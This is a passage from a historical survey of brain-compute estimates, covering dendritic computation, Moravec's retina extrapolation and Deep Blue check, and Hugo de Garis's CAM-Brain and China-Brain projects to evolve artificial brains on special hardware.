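Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought that dendrites could not add very much to the cost. His argument starts from the dendrites' shape. They form a tree, so signals merge as they travel towards the cell body, and there can be no more junctions than there are inputs. Carlsmith works through an example with 1,000 inputs. Suppose that adding an input costs one operation and that each non-linear step, such as comparing a sum with a threshold, costs ten. A point neuron then needs

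1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations.

If ten dendritic branches each handle 100 of the inputs, and the cell body combines their results, the neuron needs

10 × (100 + 10) + (10 + 10) = 1,120 operations.

The branched neuron can compute things the point neuron can't, and it takes only 11 per cent more computation to simulate. Even with as many branches as inputs, the computation would rise only about elevenfold.

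Carlsmith points out a weakness in the example. It counts operations for every input at every time step, while the estimate of 10^14 counts them only when a signal arrives. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one signal per second gets, on average, one signal per millisecond. If the program must also update 100 branches every millisecond, it does at least 100 operations on the branches for every operation on a signal. Whether the dendrites add little computation therefore depends on whether a program can skip updating them while they are inactive.

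In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues reported a result suggesting that much more computation is needed. They trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed simulation of one type of large cortical cell would respond to random inputs. The network that succeeded had seven layers of 128 channels each. It predicted the simulated cell's spikes almost perfectly and accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in its voltage.

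They then removed the effect of NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the voltage already present. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units was now enough, so most of the difficulty came from how these receptors make inputs interact.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation the large network requires. It performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. In the simple count, a neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one signal per second needs only 1,000 operations per second, twenty million times fewer. If all 10^11 neurons needed such a network, the total for the brain would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

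Kurzweil had already allowed for such complications, though on a smaller scale. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he assumed 1,000 calculations per signal to cover the important non-linear effects in neurons and their connections, and got 10^19 calculations per second. He kept 10^16 as his estimate for reproducing what the brain's regions do.

### Does a machine have to match the neuron?

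The figure of 2 × 10^21 is based on one network that was big enough to imitate one simulated cell. Beniaguev and colleagues called its size an upper bound, thought a smaller network could probably do the job, and released their data so that others could look for one. They also had it predict exact voltages and the timing of individual spikes, but a brain may not depend on either. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman (2007), changing one spike out of millions reorganised the firing of the entire network within half a second. If real brains are similar, they can hardly rely on every spike arriving exactly on time, because random noise constantly shifts spikes.

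Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system itself could perform. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, as Carlsmith notes, but nobody could use the hurricane to do a supercomputer's work. A neuron might likewise be hard to predict because of chemical details that contribute nothing to thinking.

When researchers know what a neuron does, they can sometimes model it without simulating all its details. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body in effect take logarithms, add and multiply, which a computer can do directly. In the stomach of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the muscles. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, and found that very different synapse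 strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, warned Carlsmith that its biological machinery also helps it change smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do.

Bostrom argued that neuroscientists build elaborate models of neurons because they want to understand the chemistry, while a machine needs only whatever affects the performance of the whole network. He thought simple, standard units could probably replace neurons. He even expected that engineers could replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that took less computation than simulating each neuron. But he cautioned that unless they could work out what such a group does without first building a whole brain, they would be able to reduce the computation this way only after they already had human-level AI.

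The argument that a machine needn't reproduce every detail of a neuron is probably right, but it doesn't yield a number. In most of the brain, nobody knows what task a neuron performs, so nobody can tell which details to drop. A model that predicts most of a neuron's spikes could still miss the ones that matter. Carlsmith compares such a model to one that predicts the sounds, pauses and turn-taking of a conversation but can't produce a meaningful sentence.

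As a more direct test, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living cortical neuron a task their seven-layer network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple count is far too low. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that one neuron could do this. Until someone settles the question, estimators can avoid guessing what a neuron does by starting from a larger piece of the nervous system whose job is known. The best candidate is the retina, where researchers can control the light going in and record the spikes coming out.

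## Moravec's estimate from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before they reach the brain. Moravec, who programmed robots to see, noticed that his programs did some of the same work. He counted the instructions a computer needs to do this work as fast as the retina does, then scaled that number up to the whole brain.

### The sum of 1998

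The best-known version of the estimate is in Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The human retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each axon signals either an edge (a difference in brightness from one place to the next) or motion (a difference from one moment to the next) in one patch of the image. Moravec judged that the retina does this for about ten images a second.

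Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a motion at one point of a comparable video image. Matching the retina therefore takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec put the volume of the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, so the whole brain comes to

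1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. He conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons without imitating any of them. The same division for the retina gives only 10 instructions per neuron per second. He therefore allotted the average brain neuron a hundred times as much computing as a retinal one, entirely because he scaled by volume.

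### How the figure moved

Moravec's first estimate, 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s, did not use the retina. He recalled in 2004 that he had compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) contains a similar calculation. In it, he measured a machine's power in bits per second. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely next states, and the move takes t seconds, its power is log2(N)/t.

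For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing every millisecond. They have 2^(4 × 10^10) possible next states, so the power is

4 × 10^10 bits ÷ 0.001 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

He compared this with the PDP-10, the mainframe in his laboratory, which executed an instruction in about a microsecond. Each instruction was one of 2^27 combinations of operation, register and memory address, or 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits per second. He cut this to 8.5 million because many instructions give the same result in any order. He put the brain at about a million PDP-10s, though dividing the two final figures gives nearly five million. A million machines, each running a million instructions per second, would together run 10^12 per second, the number he remembered in 2004.

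The brain's figure in this comparison is too high. Moravec's formula gives a neuron 1,000 bits per second only if it has a 50% chance of firing in each millisecond. He was estimating what the network could do in principle, and saw no particular reason why neurons could not change state that often. But a neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, which makes it very predictable, so the formula gives it only about 11 bits per second. If all 40 billion neurons fired at that rate, the brain's total would fall about ninetyfold, to 5 × 10^11 bits per second.

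The same essay applies an early version of the retina method to the whole visual system. Moravec supposed that the visual cortex was thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, one after another, to a million-point image, and that it handled ten images a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one such operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, so it would need about 160 seconds for a million points. Matching the visual system would therefore take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then reduced this to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

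In the 1980s Moravec restricted the comparison to the retina, so he no longer had to guess what a thousand layers of processing did. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, gives the same 10^9 instructions per second for the retina as his later calculation. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume. He chose "a compromise factor of 10,000", which put the brain at 10^13 instructions per second. His recollection in 2004 that he had scaled by neuron count is only partly right, since neuron count alone would have given 10^12.

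For the 1998 estimate, Moravec abandoned the compromise and scaled by volume, reasoning that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. He had already mentioned this difference in the 1980s. So the estimate rose tenfold, from 10^13 to 10^14, because he changed his mind about how to scale up from the retina, while his estimate for the retina itself did not change.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". By then his other inputs had also changed a little. He put a detection at "a few hundred" instructions and the thickness of the retina's circuitry at a tenth of a millimetre, down from half a millimetre. In a later passage, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon*, he scaled by weight, comparing 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry with a 1,500-gram brain. This gave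 a factor of 75,000, and he again rounded the total to 100 million MIPS.

### Does the retina stand for the brain?

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also printed readers' objections and his replies in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, beginning with Hanson (1998). One reader, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec treated neurons as simple on-off switches. If the microtubules inside them also compute, he wrote, the estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that his estimate already included any computation inside retinal cells, because he had compared the output of the whole retina with the output of a program rather than starting from neurons. This is the main advantage of his method over counting synapses. The method works only if the program does the same job as the retina, and if the rest of the brain does about as much computing with a given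 amount of tissue as the retina does.

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, doubted the second condition. The retina is highly optimised, fairly uniform in layout and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought his estimate might be too high, because vision matters so much for survival, and the retina has to be so thin, that it may have evolved to fit in more computation than ordinary brain tissue. But the estimate might also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and so could have evolved a better design.

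Sandberg also wanted to scale by the number of neurons, which he took to be 1,000 to 10,000 times greater in the brain than in the retina. He wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too small, but this multiplier is smaller than Moravec's, which would make the figure too large. Moravec defended scaling by volume. He argued that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should get the most computation out of each unit of volume, however many cells that takes. This is a reasonable argument about resources, but nobody has measured how much computing a cubic millimetre of cortex does, so it can't settle whether the multiplier should be 1,000 or 100,000.

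Ralph Merkle made his own retina estimate in *Brain limits*. He assumed that each ganglion cell compares the brightness at the centre of its patch with that of the surroundings 100 times a second, and that each comparison takes about 100 additions. For a million cells, that is 10^10 additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure for the retina. He scaled this up to the brain by number of nerve cells, multiplying by 100 to 10,000, and got 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second. He described this as "in good agreement" with Moravec, but the agreement is partly luck, because his higher figure for the retina offsets his lower multiplier.

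The other condition was that the vision programs do everything the retina does. Moravec thought they did, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects". Researchers have since tried to model the retina's output in more detail. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020) describes models of the retina that Baccus and his collaborators at Stanford have been developing. The models are convolutional networks, artificial neural networks that apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Carlsmith found that scaling up recent networks that predict retinal firing gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, while scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

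The two ranges don't overlap. The estimates based on the networks are probably too high because, like the network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained, these networks predict a cell's spikes, which can take far more computation than doing the cell's job. But 100 instructions per detection may be too few, since an edge detector that is good enough for a robot might leave out something that the brain relies on.

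### Comparisons with the visual cortex

Recognising objects is closer to thought than detecting edges is, and programs that do it can be compared with a larger part of the brain. The forum post *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* notes that these programs label images about as well as people do. It matches them with the visual cortex and extrapolates to the whole brain, but warns that this gives no sharp bounds and doesn't show whether other algorithms could do the job with much less computing power.

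A rough version of the sum shows where the uncertainty lies. At 10^10 FLOP per image, the classifier ResNet-152 needs 10^11 FLOP/s to label ten images a second. Suppose that it does a tenth of the work of a region that makes up a tenth of the brain. The brain total is then

10^11 × 10 × 10 = 10^13 FLOP/s.

If the classifier does only a thousandth of the region's work, the total is 10^15. Nobody knows the right fraction. The classifier labels photographs, while the visual cortex helps people follow moving objects, judge distances and recognise things in poor light.

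Carlsmith gives less weight to all these comparisons than to counts of synapses and neurons. In his study, hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), he explains that he doesn't know how much computing it would take to replicate the functions fully, what exactly the visual cortex does, or how far the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range from counting, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, isn't much too low.

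### The Deep Blue check

Moravec thought that chess supported his figure. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed

200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second

to keep up. That is about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Since Kasparov and the machine played about equally well, Moravec inferred that Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. He found this plausible for perhaps the best player ever, and counted it in favour of the retina estimate.

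The chess comparison is weak support for Moravec's brain estimate, because a very different result would have seemed just as plausible. Moravec himself rated people's ability to do general-purpose calculation, such as working through a program by hand, at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. That is an efficiency of less than one part in 10^14. If people can use their brains that inefficiently for an unnatural task, an efficiency of 1/3,000 at chess would not have been surprising, and the same reasoning would then have supported a brain estimate a hundred times higher. The comparison doesn't set a minimum for the estimate either, because Deep Blue relied on brute-force search.

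### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec used his estimates to explain why AI had disappointed people. In 1976 he compared the field with early aviation, writing that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and that engineers learn aerodynamics faster once they have bad aeroplanes to experiment with. He argued that AI researchers knew brute-force solutions to most of their problems but their computers were too slow to run them, so they looked for efficient methods that might not exist. McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas AI then had.

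Computers became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributes this to funding. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later, so they got cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990, when 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, there was little left to save, and the power available to each program rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

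Robots' abilities seemed to rise with computing power. According to Moravec, a robot with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track a patch of complicated grey shading, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. The best programs at 1 MIPS were small and carefully written by hand, but those at 100 MIPS had so many adjustable numbers that learning procedures set them better than programmers could. Programs for reading printed text also changed from hand-made detectors for parts of letters to systems that learned from examples. If Moravec was right, faster hardware reduced the amount that programmers had to know.

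He also argued that so many of his colleagues had thought their computers fast enough because the machines did arithmetic thousands of times faster than people, who are extremely bad at it. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he recalls that when researchers first connected cameras and arms to computers that reasoned about as well as college freshmen, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that the belief that computers were fast enough "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is "preposterous for sensing".

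Hanson pointed out that this evidence came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. Those researchers chose problems where they thought the obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and progress in chess is weak evidence about those problems. He also asked whose computer was supposed to matter. If progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

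Moravec answered the second point with a small model. He assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that researchers start with 100 MIPS each, and that the cost of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary machines would then have enough power in year 20. Ten researchers with machines a hundred times as powerful would have it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's case, because his answer implies that hardware determines the pace of progress only while enough people are working out how to use it.

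Włodzisław Duch, a computational neuroscientist, made a similar objection, citing the Fifth Generation project. It had advertised how many logical inferences its computers would make per second, and "not much came out of it". He thought speed was necessary, but so was the right structure, which chess programs had and programs for everyday reasoning lacked. Moravec replied that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. He pointed out that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak.

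Moravec still needed a reason to expect the software to follow. Intelligence had evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, which suggested to him that it was not so hard to build. He estimated that natural selection had needed at most 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and expected engineers to need far fewer because they could look at the results. He planned to improve robots in small steps that roughly followed the evolution of animal brains, with each generation useful enough to pay for the next.

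Another reader, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, thought the hardware might already be affordable. He guessed that programmable chips costing less than $6,000 could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power on other problems too, which would make human-level AI "merely" a matter of programming. He mentioned that de Garis was using such chips to simulate neurons. Moravec had seen special-purpose machines fail before. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. But he said he looked forward to seeing what programmable chips could do for AI.

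## De Garis's plan to evolve an artificial brain

De Garis was using the programmable chips that Clemmensen mentioned to get round the software problem. Like McCarthy, he thought that nobody knew how to design a mind, but he hoped design would be unnecessary, since natural selection had produced brains without a designer. He proposed to have a computer breed small neural circuits by trial and selection, and then to join thousands of them into an artificial brain. His project, CAM-Brain, began in 1993 at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. It aimed to build, by 2001, a brain of a billion artificial neurons, about a hundredth of the number in a human brain.

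### Building what nobody can design

De Garis's idea grew out of his doctoral work. Around 1990 he evolved artificial neural networks that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then made a four-legged creature called Lizzy, with a separate network for each behaviour, such as turning left or pecking at food. Other networks detected signals from Lizzy's surroundings, so it could approach prey and run from predators. In the 1996 conference paper *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis recalled that nearly every network he tried to evolve had worked. But each new network slowed the simulation. According to *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001), his Macintosh could not practically run more than about a dozen.

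De Garis used a genetic algorithm. The program starts with a population of random strings of 0s and 1s, called chromosomes, each encoding a possible design. It builds and tests every design and gives it a numerical score called its fitness. It then discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with a few random changes, sometimes combining two of them, and tests the new population. After hundreds of generations, the best design may do its job well, even though nobody chose how it works.

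De Garis called building complex systems with such methods "evolutionary engineering". He defended it with a principle he called "complexity independence", which holds that a system's internal complexity doesn't matter so long as its fitness scores keep rising. A genetic algorithm uses only those scores, whereas a human designer has to understand how the parts interact, which becomes impossible with enough parts. De Garis accepted that the evolved systems would tend to be black boxes, and he and his colleagues later described the approach as superior engineering but inferior science.

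The principle is true, but it gives no reason to expect that the scores will keep rising, and it assumes that someone can compute a score. Scoring walking legs is easy, because one can measure how far they get. Nobody had a comparable test for a brain, so de Garis planned to evolve small modules with simple tasks.

### Growing a circuit

De Garis grew the circuits in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a fixed set of states. At every tick of a clock, a table of rules determines each cell's new state based only on its current state and those of its neighbours. Ordinary computer memory could hold a very large grid cheaply, and special machines for updating one quickly already existed.

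In his first, two-dimensional version, axons and dendrites were trails three cells wide. The chromosome was a sequence of signals that travelled down the middle of a trail and made its end extend, turn or split. An axon and a dendrite formed a synapse wherever they collided. A signal weakened steadily as it travelled from the synapse to the neuron, so evolution could change a connection's strength by changing its length.

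De Garis wrote the rules by hand, and evolution altered only the chromosomes. The two-dimensional version took 11,000 rules, even after he reduced possible collisions by restricting how the trails could grow. He needed a third dimension so that trails could pass one another, and he expected that version to take about 150,000 rules. By April 1996, after most of three years of hand-coding, he had more than 160,000 and was still not quite finished. (De Garis and Korkin later gave the figure as over 60,000.) Repeating each of the 160,000 rules for 24 orientations brought the total to nearly four million.

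Electronic circuits could not implement so many rules directly. The team therefore switched to a much simpler model called CoDi, for "collect and distribute", which used one-bit signals instead of eight-bit ones. This model fitted onto field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can change by loading a string of bits. Genobyte, a company founded by the engineer Michael Korkin, used 72 of these chips to build the CAM-Brain Machine. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, described the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

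1. Start with a cube of blank cells, 24 along each edge, or 13,824 in all. A chromosome of about 91,000 bits places the neurons and gives every cell six bits of growth instructions.
2. Let the neurons send growth signals into the blank cells around them. A cell that receives one becomes part of an axon or a dendrite and passes the signal on in the directions its six bits allow, until the trails fill the cube.
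3. Send in streams of pulses. Axon cells spread them and dendrite cells collect them. Each pulse that reaches a neuron adds one to its counter or subtracts one, depending on the connection, and the neuron fires when the count exceeds a threshold.
4. Compare the module's output with a target that the user has specified. The closer the match, the higher the fitness.
5. Keep the best chromosomes, combine and mutate them, and repeat the growth and testing for several hundred generations.
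6. Store the best circuit in memory and evolve the next module. People whom de Garis called brain architects then decide which modules send signals to which.

The cube has room for one neuron in every 12 cells, which makes 1,152 neurons per module, and the machine could store 32,768 modules:

1,152 × 32,768 = 37.7 million neurons.

The team rounded this to 40 million. Later descriptions of the machine give 64,000 modules and 75 million neurons, still less than a tenth of the original goal. The neurons had also become much simpler. In 1996 de Garis allowed about 25,000 cells for each three-dimensional neuron and its connections, but the new model needed only 12.

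### About a second per module

To evolve one module, the team expected to test up to 100 circuits in each of up to 600 generations, and to update every cell up to 1,000 times in each test:

100 × 600 × 1,000 × 13,824 = 829 billion cell updates.

De Garis's team at first used a CAM-8, a machine built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to run cellular automata, which made about 200 million updates a second. At that rate, evolving one module took 69 minutes, so 10,000 modules would have taken well over a year.

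The CAM-Brain Machine made between 114 and 152 billion updates a second, depending on its clock setting. The team usually quoted 150 billion and wrote that it would evolve a module in about a second. By their own estimate of the work, it would take

829 ÷ 150 ≈ 5.5 seconds.

One second is about right for a shorter run, with 100 circuits and 100 generations, which needs 138 billion updates. But de Garis, Andrzej Buller and colleagues, who had real machines by 2001, put the time for this shorter run at "a few seconds" in *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (2001) and *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)* (2001). The original claim was therefore too optimistic, but the error makes little practical difference, because even at 5.5 seconds per module the machine could evolve all 32,768 modules in about 50 hours.

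The hardware was better than de Garis had hoped. In 1996 he extrapolated the progress of electronics and predicted that a machine of 2001 would make about 51 billion updates a second. The CAM-Brain Machine, which researchers began using in December 1999, was two to three times as fast.

The planned artificial brain was still far too slow to match a person by de Garis's own measure. He and his colleagues calculated that its neurons would process up to 13.5 gigabytes per second, or about 10^11 bits per second. This is a hundred-thousandth of the 10^16 he gave for the human brain. It would have been unfair to expect human abilities from it, and the team planned only to use it to control a robot kitten.

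People would have needed more than 300 times as long as the machine. The team assumed that an engineer would take half an hour to decide what a module should do, what signals it should receive and produce, and how to connect it. For 32,000 modules this comes to 16,000 hours, or two years of work for four people. The estimate includes time to write down each specification but none to find out which 32,000 modules would add up to a brain, a gap similar to the one in Turing's plan for sixty programmers.

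### What the modules could do

While they waited for the machine, de Garis and his colleagues simulated its modules in software. They began with exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. After about 20 generations, a module got 240 of 256 output bits right. A perfect score was impossible because signals take time to cross the cube. Another module had to produce 30 zeros, then 20 ones, then 20 zeros, and it did this perfectly after about 150 generations. On a longer pattern of five blocks, the score levelled off at about 96 per cent.

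The result that impressed the team most was a motion detector modelled on cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual system of cats. The module received input from a 12-by-12 grid of points. It could tell a moving line from noise, producing 35 more pulses over 90 ticks when a horizontal line moved down the grid than when 12 points lit up at random. The cat's cells also distinguish between lines at different angles and speeds, but the team reported no test of the module with other lines.

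Within a few hundred generations, selection had produced working circuits that nobody had designed. This was surprisingly fast for chromosomes of up to 91,000 bits. The team suggested that the search succeeded quickly because so many different circuits could do each job. However, a programmer could have done any of these jobs in a few lines of code. The experiments show that evolution can replace a designer on easy problems, but de Garis needed it to solve problems too hard for a designer.

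Even on simple problems, the modules soon reached a limit, which de Garis and Korkin called evolvable capacity. They reported that a module could follow a random target curve fairly well, but only for a short time. To control a robot for longer, they proposed dividing the target into slices of time and evolving a separate module for each. A single module's fitness had stopped rising, which the complexity-independence principle allows, so people had to design a way around the limit.

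The one-bit signals may have been partly to blame. De Garis had used signals of 8 to 10 bits in his doctoral work and thought those networks evolved remarkably well, though they had limits too. He expected later chips to allow richer models. De Garis (2002) returned to the problem in *Evolvability limits*, with a new neural model for a second-generation machine.

### The kitten and the bankruptcy

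The first artificial brain was supposed to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with a camera, microphones and 23 motors. In *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a talk, de Garis described the kitten as "purely a means to show off" what the brain could do. The team could not evolve the kitten's movements on the robot, because testing tens of thousands of circuits on a mechanical body would take far too long. They planned to evolve the movements in simulation software instead, and admitted that this went against their reason for building fast hardware.

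De Garis was more confident in public. A December 1997 mailing-list message, *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, quotes his website's claim that the group already had 10 million neurons and would reach a billion on time. A neuron count is little evidence of ability. In 1996 he had a poster of 100,000 neurons that a CAM-8 had grown, but growing neurons only takes memory. He had not given them anything to do together, and the same was probably true of the 10 million.

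When the CAM-Brain Machine started working, de Garis had never tried joining large numbers of modules. In a February 2000 e-mail, he called this his "biggest challenge" and wrote that he would need several dozen engineers to specify the modules (de Garis 2000, *Re*). He was then moving to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for half a million dollars.

In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Broderick (2002) relayed de Garis's account of what happened next. The machine kept cutting off the power in Starlab's old building and worked properly only after a move to a larger one. Starlab did not pay for it in full, so the engineer who had supplied it switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month and found it "breath taking". Genobyte had built four, and he supposed most of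 the others were unused. Replacing them would have required a redesign, because the manufacturer had stopped making the chips.

The bankruptcy explains why the project ended when it did, but the plan might have failed even with more money. In 2001 the group was still testing single modules on the hardware, and de Garis and colleagues wrote that these had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them. The group had not yet faced the problem of joining thousands of modules.

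### Where the design problem went

*Hugo de Garis*, an early profile on the website of AI researcher Ben Goertzel, praises the CAM-Brain Machine as a "huge boon" to AI research. Goertzel later worked with de Garis in China. The profile's main criticism is that the user must specify exactly what output a network should give for each input. Many things that people learn, such as how to interact with other minds, have no exact right output.

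The requirement is even harder to meet inside a brain. If a module moves a leg, an engineer can observe how a real leg moves and use that as the target. But most modules in a large brain would send signals only to other modules. Nobody can specify those signals without knowing how the brain divides up its work, and evolution was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Joining the modules requires the same knowledge. In 1996 de Garis thought he might evolve the connections as well as the modules. He didn't know whether to evolve two modules together or finish one before starting the next, and his philosophy was "first build the tool, and then play with it". He took inspiration from a map of the regions and connections in a monkey's cortex, but noted that it didn't explain how the brain works. By 2001 the plan was for brain architects to make the connections "by hand". The complexity-independence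 principle could then apply only inside a module of about a thousand neurons.

Natural selection worked without an architect or targets for the inner parts, because it acted on whole animals. A builder could copy this by scoring only the behaviour of the finished robot. But the search would then have to find every module and connection at once, which would take far more than the 60,000 tests de Garis allowed for a single module.

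In 2002 de Garis hoped that quantum computers would make evolution unnecessary by testing every possible chromosome at once. Even if they could, this would only speed up the search, and they would still need a fitness score to identify a good brain.

In the same profile, de Garis said that real AI was still many decades away and that "our present tools are too primitive". Researchers didn't know what an idea was or how the brain stored memories. He thought they would have to wait a decade or two for instruments that could scan a brain, and then analyse the results with much more powerful computers. This is a reasonable defence of the project's small results, but it implies that the builders of a human-level machine will have to understand the brain, which removes much of the appeal of evolutionary engineering.

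### The China-Brain Project

De Garis tried again at Xiamen University in China, where in 2008 he began a four-year, 3 million yuan project to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved modules. In 2009, *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Shi and colleagues, described a 10.5 million yuan project with 10,000 to 50,000 modules, with thousands of pattern detectors to guide a two-legged robot.

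De Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), in *The China Brain Project*, no longer needed a rare machine to evolve the modules. They used a high-powered personal computer that could evolve one in seconds, though human architects still had to specify the connections. The team had also planned to evolve modules to control the robot's 25 motors, but decided to use the manufacturer's software after seeing how well it worked. That software handled walking, which was the first behaviour de Garis had evolved, twenty years earlier.

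De Garis and his co-authors called the result a hybrid of evolved modules, the manufacturer's software and ordinary code. He retired in late 2010. In 2011, the project's last year, they were still writing about what the brain "will eventually contain".

### One bit per atom

By the time of the China project, de Garis was counting on nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, to supply the missing neuroscience. He predicted in *The Artilect War* that molecule-sized robots would show how the brain works, and that researchers would simulate entire brains, study them and develop a general theory of intelligence. He still thought builders would need evolutionary engineering because a brain has so many connections. This fits his own projects, in which evolution could fill in the modules but people had to supply the plan.

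The same technology would also produce the hardware for an artilect, his word for a machine far more intelligent than people. He extrapolated Moore's law to a memory that stored one bit on each atom by about 2020. A handheld device would then hold a trillion trillion bits, or 10^24. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond, it would change state 10^15 times a second, and the device would make

10^24 × 10^15 = 10^39 bit flips per second.

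De Garis gave the answer as roughly 10^40, ten times higher than his own inputs imply. That figure is still possible for a handheld object, since 200 grams of carbon contain about 10^25 atoms. His figures for an asteroid-sized computer are even less precise, at 10^55 flips per second in 2001 and 10^52 in the later paper. He realised that conventional circuits of this density would destroy themselves with heat, and he relied on reversible computing, which calculates without erasing information, to avoid this.

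The forecast for 2020 was wrong. A one-terabyte memory card that weighs a quarter of a gram uses hundreds of millions of atoms per bit, counting the whole card. Physicists at IBM stored a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they had to keep the atom close to absolute zero and read it with a specialised microscope. Processors run at a few billion cycles per second, some 200,000 times slower than femtosecond switching. De Garis had been more cautious in 2001, when he and Korkin placed such machines 50 to 100 years in the future.

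These errors don't much affect the question of human-level AI. By de Garis's own estimate of 10^16, a machine could match the brain's processing rate with technology far cruder than one bit per atom. The atomic figures concern how far machines might surpass people once somebody knows how to make them intelligent. De Garis predicted that a dispute over whether to build artilects would lead to a war late in this century that would kill billions.

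## What it costs to copy a brain in software

De Garis wanted brain scans so that researchers could study them and develop a theory of intelligence. Whole brain emulation would use similar scans to make much of that theory unnecessary. The builders would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope. Software would trace every neuron and synapse through the stack of images, and another program would run the resulting model.

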